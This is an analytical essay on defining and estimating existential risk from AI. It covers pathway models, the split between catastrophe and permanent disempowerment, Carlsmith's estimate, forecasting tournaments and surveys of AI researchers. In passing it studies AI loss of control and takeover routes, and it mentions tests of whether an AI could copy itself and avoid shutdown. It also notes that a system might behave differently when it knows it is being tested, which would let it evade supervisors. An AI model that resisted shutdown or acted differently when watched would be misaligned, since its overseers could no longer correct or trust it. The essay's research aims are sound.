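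Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this threatens humanity's survival by itself. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered from the same blackout.

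A definition that requires a single catastrophic event can miss harm that accumulates over many events. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's remark that he uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and not for a combination of events that is bad in total. Suppose 22 disruptions each destroy 10% of the expected value that remains. Together they destroy about 90% of it, but each falls far short of the 50% or 90% loss that Greaves suggests as a threshold, so none would count as an existential catastrophe on its own. Greaves's inequality can count the whole series as one if the event C is defined as all 22 disruptions together.

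Ord could reply that even a slow decline has a decisive moment, when recovery becomes impossible, and he could call the trigger in Kasirzadeh's definition the catastrophe. But this would repeat the problem with the dictatorship and the supervolcano, where using the simple definition means attributing the loss to the eruption even though most of it happened earlier. People who used that definition here would guard the power stations and give too little attention to the distrust that made a blackout fatal.

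Kasirzadeh considers a stronger objection, that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Arepo's model, for instance, allows civilisation to collapse and rebuild many times. Showing that the 2040 disaster is existential would require a separate argument that survivors couldn't rebuild.

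### One pathway, step by step

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks: sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin first classifies each risk along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does somebody mean to cause harm? |
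| Competency | Does the harm come from an AI system's abilities or from its failures? |
| Entity | Do humans cause it, or AI systems, or both? |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? |
| Linearity | Does it follow a direct path, or involve feedback and cascades? |
| Reach | Does it spread to people outside the activity? |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect? |

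The classification is meant to suggest general remedies. For example, if harm comes from several interacting agents, testing each one separately won't be enough. Chin then traces a pathway for each risk from a *hazard* (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. These pathways suggest more specific remedies.

For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose their autonomy.

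1. Developers build AI systems with general abilities.
2. People and businesses use them widely.
3. The systems displace humans from jobs that pay a living.
4. Those humans can't afford what they need to survive.
5. Humans lose their autonomy.

Many people would accept the first two steps and argue about the third. The fourth follows from the third only with an assumption about politics, since governments could tax the profits and support people who have no work. Chin similarly concludes that, because most people want useful AI, much of the prevention has to come later, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

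The last step also needs more support. Poor people can still vote, organise and change the law, and the pathway includes no reason why they would lose that ability or why the loss would last. This gap matters less for Chin than for an argument about existential risk, because Chin counts several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as catastrophic, even if the world later recovers.

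Chin's historical comparison has the same limitation. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices, which rebounded in less than half an hour. Traders had spent years adopting the algorithms, so the crash supports Chin's point that slow adoption can end in sudden failure. But because prices recovered so quickly, it is poor evidence for permanent loss.

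Some of the classifications are debatable too. Chin treats the harm from biological weapons as largely confined to those directly involved, although most victims of an epidemic would be bystanders. Chin's text lists competency and order as variable for gradual loss of control, but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each pathway covers only one scenario and is given no probability.

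### Where the chain ends

A pathway can be convincing for most of its length and still stop short of an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore separate the possible endpoints:

- In a *recoverable catastrophe*, humans survive and can preserve or restore enough of civilisation and of their influence over it.
- In an *irreversible collapse*, humans may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation.
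- In *permanent disempowerment*, humans may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.
- In *extinction*, no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.

Only the last three are existential. They can overlap, and humanity doesn't have to pass through one to reach another. Evidence for one endpoint isn't automatically evidence for the next. For example, evidence that AI could wreck the world economy doesn't establish that it could kill people on remote islands.

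The notation keeps these claims apart:

- E_bio, E_civ and E_agency are extinction, permanent loss of civilisation's capacity, and permanent loss of human influence.
- E means that at least one of the three happens.
- C is a specified catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and p_cat is its probability.
- Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if C happens.

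The total probability of an existential outcome is then

P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without C).

The final term covers existential outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe, for example a gradual and permanent loss of influence. Suppose C has a 10% chance of happening, humanity would have a 90% chance of avoiding all three endpoints if it did, and there is a 3% chance of reaching an endpoint without it. The total risk is 1% + 3% = 4%, and an estimate that covered only catastrophes would leave out three quarters of it.

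This division differs from Kasirzadeh's. Her 2040 scenario builds gradually, but it ends in a global catastrophe, so it belongs to the term with p_cat. Chin's workers could lose their influence without a catastrophe, and if the loss were permanent, their case would belong to the final term.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against calculating Q_cat by multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint. Suppose that, after a catastrophe, extinction has a probability of 5% and each of the other two endpoints has a probability of 10%. Multiplying 95%, 90% and 90% gives a 77% chance of avoiding all three. But the true figure is 75% if the endpoints never occur together, and it could be as high as 90% if the same disasters cause all of them.

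They also point out that Q_cat can fall while the world gets safer. In the example above, 9 of the 10 percentage points of catastrophe are recoverable. A policy might prevent 6 of those points but only 0.2 of the remaining one. The probability of catastrophe would then be 3.8%, of which 0.8 points are existential, so Q_cat would fall from 90% to 79%. But existential risk through catastrophe would also fall, from 1% to 0.8%. Anyone who judged the policy only by the chance of recovery after a catastrophe would wrongly reject it.

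Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that AI could endanger humanity without being conscious or hostile, but that advanced AI doesn't by itself imply extinction. Anyone who claims an existential danger has to explain why safeguards would fail and why the result would be permanent. They add that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that it never will. They give no probability for any endpoint.

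Deciding which losses of influence count still requires a moral judgment. Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the idea, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Carlsmith treated the claim that it is a catastrophe as a separate premise and gave it a 95% probability. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, a sufficiently extensive and permanent loss is existential. A benevolent machine government could therefore be harmless in Barrett and Baum's analysis, probably a catastrophe in Carlsmith's, and a catastrophe by definition in Sienicki and Sienicki's.

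### Multiplying many guesses

Splitting an argument into many steps can make almost any conclusion look improbable. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Suppose an argument has six steps that each deserve 98%, but a cautious analyst gives each one 90%. The analyst gets 53% overall instead of 89%. If the analyst then splits each step in two and gives each half 90%, the result falls to 28% without any new evidence. Carlsmith mentions this problem, which Yudkowsky has called the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

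As a check, Carlsmith restates his argument with three premises and gives them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. The shorter version's probability should be no lower than the original's, because it also covers cases where people lack strong incentives to build the systems, but the difference is small enough that it could come from rounding. The check is weak because he tried to make the two versions agree and had grown used to thinking in six steps.

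His better reply is that short arguments have the opposite fault. If an outcome requires six things to go wrong, people asked for one overall probability can easily forget some of them. Multiplying probabilities can mislead people, but a direct guess may be no less misleading.

Dependence between the steps can also push the product too low. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and that three steps towards disaster each have a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a reckless one. Each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The true probability is

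0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 26%.

The mistake is to keep using 50% after the first step. If the first step has happened, the world is probably reckless, so the second step has a 68% chance. If the first two have happened, the third has a 76% chance. Carlsmith's method allows for this because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. But it is hard to imagine having really learned that they are true, especially when one finds them unlikely.

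Dependence can also work in the other direction. A $1 trillion disaster would mean that people had failed to control AI so far, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith considers both effects when he gives his fifth premise 40%. Somebody who thinks only a disaster would persuade governments to cooperate should choose a lower figure.

### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith accepts that the product of his premises' probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from AI that seeks power, because the outcome could occur even if some premises are false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes catastrophes in which no AI system seeks power, which rules out Chin's pathway and most of Kasirzadeh's story.

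These omissions could matter more than any error within the chain. If there were five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 23%. A reader who took Carlsmith's 5% as the whole risk from AI would then underestimate that risk by a factor of more than four.

Barrett and Baum put boxes marked "other" in many parts of their tree. These show that the list may be incomplete, but they don't help anyone decide what probability to assign. An analyst who enters zero makes a strong claim without evidence, and one who enters 20% may have no evidence either.

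Omitted routes are not a reason to believe that every published figure is too low. Carlsmith also doubts his own argument more generally, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He tried to allow for this, and for the fact that most people he talks to about AI already worry about it.

### How much the figures convey

A product such as 5.1% is less precise than it looks. Carlsmith tells readers to hold his numbers "very lightly", and says his main estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. When he tries low and high values for the premises, the result ranges from about 1% to 40%. Because the probabilities are multiplied, much smaller changes in each premise are enough to produce this range. Six premises at 46% each give 1%, six at 61% give 5%, and six at 86% give 40%.

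Carlsmith still gives numbers because he thinks they are more informative than "significant risk," a phrase one person could use to mean 2% and another 40%. He also admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, so two people who give different probabilities may have different events in mind. Exact wording would help, but he warns that it can exclude cases that matter. For example, an argument that required exactly $1 trillion of damage within one year would leave out a slower disaster that was just as bad.

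Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision but makes a model less useful for choosing between policies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly to prioritize safeguards or decide how much risk to accept. A government that can fund only one safeguard can learn from Chin's diagrams where each would act, but not which would do the most good.

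Formulas without numbers can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as the capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to control them. The subtraction means nothing unless both can be measured on the same scale, and they say that nobody has an agreed way to do this. Their equation for P(E), by contrast, follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whatever the figures are and can be used to find a missing term, though not its value.

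They would have researchers estimate narrower probabilities instead, such as how often supervisors notice a specified kind of dangerous behaviour in time, and how often their intervention works when they do. Experiments can estimate both for particular systems. If supervisors notice 90% of cases and stop 80% of those, 28% still get through. That figure would be useful even if nobody agreed on the probability of extinction. However, a future system might behave differently when it knows that people are testing it, so the same supervisors might catch far fewer cases outside the tests.

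## What happens when forecasters are given exact definitions

Vague phrases like "significant risk", which Carlsmith wanted to avoid, caused problems in intelligence agencies decades ago, and researchers have since measured how much such phrases reduce accuracy. They have also given people with opposing views the same definition of catastrophe to see how much disagreement remains.

### "A serious possibility"

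In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the phrase, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds it meant. Kent had in mind 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

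Ten years later, the same kind of misunderstanding affected a decision. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) introduce their study, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, with this episode.

Kent's remedy was a table of five phrases.

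| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts wrote. Kent admitted this, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

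The table would be of little use for existential risk anyway. Ord's estimate of one in six falls in a gap between the ranges for two phrases, and 3% and 12% both count as "almost certainly not".

### What rounding costs

Friedman and his co-authors tested whether numbers carry more information than words. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

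They then rounded every forecast to the middle of its verbal category. With three categories, for example, forecasts of 70%, 80% and 95% all become 83.3%. The table gives the average increase in error for everyone and for the *superforecasters*, the 2% who had performed best each year.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as with "we judge that" | 31% | 562% |
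| Three levels of confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40% |
| Seven official ranges, narrower at the ends | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Rounding increased the superforecasters' errors by such large percentages partly because those errors were small to begin with. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding to the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges turns 2% into about 7%, which multiplies the squared error by nearly 13, but only to about 0.005.

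Most estimates of existential risk fall in the lowest range of the probability scale, where the evidence is mixed. Rounding forecasts at the two ends of the scale made superforecasters' predictions much less accurate. For forecasters as a whole, it raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly reduced the error on the median question. So when ordinary forecasters distinguish between probabilities such as 3% and 10%, the distinction may add little accuracy.

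People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the study can't show whether fine distinctions between probabilities are worth making in forecasts about 2100. Because every question had to be exact enough for a judge to record the answer, the study shows the value of precise probabilities only for events that somebody has already defined. It didn't test what defining the events achieves.

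### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, and the tournament paid those who persuaded others.

The tournament used two operational definitions, meaning definitions that state what observation would settle the matter:

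- A *catastrophe* kills more than 10% of humans within five years.
- *Extinction* reduces the human population below 5,000.

These definitions settle some of the cases that troubled Arepo. Covid-19 killed about 0.25% of humanity by his figure of 20 million deaths, far short of a catastrophe. But the definitions differ from what many people mean by the terms. Humanity would count as extinct if only a few thousand people survived, even if their descendants rebuilt civilisation, and a permanent world dictatorship might meet neither definition.

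Experts and superforecasters still disagreed when given exact definitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. Another post, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives the median forecasts.

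| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: experts on AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction: experts on AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Defining catastrophe and extinction separately helps to locate the disagreement. Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe suggests that experts see about a 25% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. These estimates are rough, because the ratio of two medians may not match any individual's opinion. But they suggest that the groups disagree much more about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity than about what would happen afterwards.

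The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, but the chance of extinction at 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. Two people who agreed on all these estimates could still disagree about which is "the bigger risk" if one meant catastrophe and the other meant extinction.

### Why the gap stayed open

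*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Differences in wording are unlikely to be the main reason the disagreement persisted, since everyone was answering the same questions. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that people differ in how dangerous they think the world is in general.

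The definitions may have left some ambiguity, because a death toll doesn't show what caused the deaths. In Kasirzadeh's story, years of distrust and unemployment caused by AI turn a blackout into a series of wars. If those wars killed a billion people, forecasters could agree on every event and still disagree about whether the deaths counted as an AI catastrophe.

The participants also differed in ways unrelated to definitions. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the institute's announcement said that 51% of the experts had dropped out and that discussion was slow. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. The participants' failure to agree after four months of argument is therefore weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it appears.

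A survey after the tournament asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's from 2% to 6%. With the deadline extended to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. With both changes, the experts' estimate fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to a little over twice, but the gap between them grew from about 2 percentage points to 4.

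The definition mattered here too. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. It also asked about "transformative AI", defined by a year in which the world economy is at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. With that condition, the experts' figure for 2100 was 3% instead of 6%, while the superforecasters' stayed at 1%.

### Sceptics and worried experts

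*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller study that the institute ran after the tournament. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read, wrote and talked to each other, including by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

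Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that began before 2100. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stayed below one million.

This definition replaces the vague "unrecoverable" with a number, but nobody could confirm the result for a million years. It also leaves out much of what worries people about AI. If billions of prosperous humans permanently lost all influence over the future, Carlsmith would probably call that an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't count under this definition.

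The median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, so even the small change in this group wasn't all due to the sceptics.

Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried participants. But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything that matters, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

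These disagreements rested on different ideas of what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. No definition of "existential catastrophe" could settle which starting point was better.

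### Looking for a test

The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

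One reason good cruxes are hard to find is mathematical. A person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability. So if two people agree on the probability of each test result, and the more worried one will remain more worried whatever the result, the average later gap between their estimates equals the present one, and neither should expect it to shrink.

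If two forecasters predict different results from a test, the test can be expected to bring their estimates closer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worried expert thinks METR is 80% likely to find a dangerous ability. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and would change that to 29% if METR finds the ability and 9% if it doesn't. A sceptic thinks METR is only 20% likely to find it. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and would change that to 3% if METR finds the ability and 0.5% if it doesn't. The gap between their estimates is now 24 percentage points. It would grow to 26 if METR found the ability and shrink to 8.5 if it didn't. Someone who thought both results equally likely would expect a gap of about 17.

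Researchers who want to settle a dispute should look for near-term predictions on which the two sides differ. These were hard to find in the study, partly because different questions mattered to each side. The worried group's best cruxes tended to be about whether AI could be made safe, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power.

### A longer horizon and more outcomes

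The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the study asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. Besides extinction, these harms included AI halving the human population and AI causing people's average rating of their own wellbeing to fall below 4 out of 10. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

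| | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Some of the original disagreement was therefore about what "AI risk" covers and over what period. It would be a serious mistake to read the sceptics' 0.12% as a prediction that AI would go well. Several of them thought their own figures were worryingly high.

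The comparison changes both the deadline and the outcomes, so it doesn't show which change mattered more. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant annual risk, about 2.7% of it would fall before 2100, more than twenty times their estimate for existential catastrophe. So they must expect most of the danger to come later, or think the less extreme harms are much more likely, or both. Rosenberg and colleagues say the sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, which suggests that the extra outcomes explain much of the difference.

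The two groups still disagreed about timing. The study asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Like the two researchers who disagreed about how close the world is to unfriendly AI, the groups could agree on what lies ahead and still want different actions this decade.

Forecasters who disagree about the odds might still agree on what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

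### Similar questions, different answers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 edition, which had 2,778 participants. Each participant answered a general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI and one of three more specific questions about extinction.

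| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How likely are extremely bad effects, "e.g. human extinction"? | 5% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| How likely is this to happen because humans can't control advanced AI? | 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause it within 100 years? | 5% |

The median in the third row is twice the median in the second, though it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, and some of the difference could be chance. Mentioning loss of control may also have raised the estimates by giving people a particular story to imagine.

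AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the four results as robust because the median was at least 5% for every wording of the question. This is fair if the aim is to learn whether many researchers take the danger seriously. DailyAI reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question, gave it at least a 10% chance. But the answers can't support fine comparisons. If the median rose from 5% to 10% between two surveys that used different wording, nobody could tell whether researchers had become more worried.

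The figures also aren't comparable with the tournament's 3% for AI extinction, because "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers two of the endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki separate.

The format of the answer can change people's estimates even when the event is the same. The institute surveyed members of the public alongside its tournament, and a commenter on its announcement pointed out that people who gave odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute replied that they were surprised by the size of the effect, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. Another commenter suspected that the examples shown with the question had mattered more than the use of odds. Either way, many respondents can't have had a definite probability in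 mind before they were asked.

### Settling a term by vote

"Artificial general intelligence" is hard to define by any single measurement. The 2022 tournament avoided the problem in one question by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The institute's panel of June 2026 instead counts AGI as having arrived when most panellists vote that it has.

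A vote gives a clear result without anyone having to list every ability that AGI requires, and it depends less on one person's opinions. But forecasters then have to predict when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. Somebody who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 14 of 30 members think AGI has arrived, replacing two doubters with two believers would create a majority without any change in the technology.

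A panel voting by majority can even decide that each condition in a definition is met but that the definition as a whole is not. Suppose three panellists agree that AGI must be able to do all kinds of office work and must do it reliably. One thinks a new system meets both conditions, another thinks it meets only the first, and the third thinks it meets only the second. Two of them think it can do all the work and two think it is reliable, but only one will vote that AGI has arrived.

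Voting would work less well for "existential catastrophe". Extinction would leave nobody to vote, and a world dictatorship could choose the panel.

### What the resolved questions can settle

By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on clean technology. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

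Overall, the superforecasters and the experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple prediction that nothing would change. The institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of existential risk, so these results give little reason to favour either the worried or the sceptical forecasters.

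The tournament could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions about those years it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of experts gave 0.24%, both well below their groups' medians. But the top expert group contained only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may simply mean they knew how superforecasters think.

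Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. Superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause extinction by 2100, and experts gave 97%. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

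Even the much wider gap in the 2024 study would be hard to settle this way. The sceptics gave a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI, and the worried participants gave 80%. If someone now thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe should raise their probability that the sceptics were right from 50% to only about 56%.
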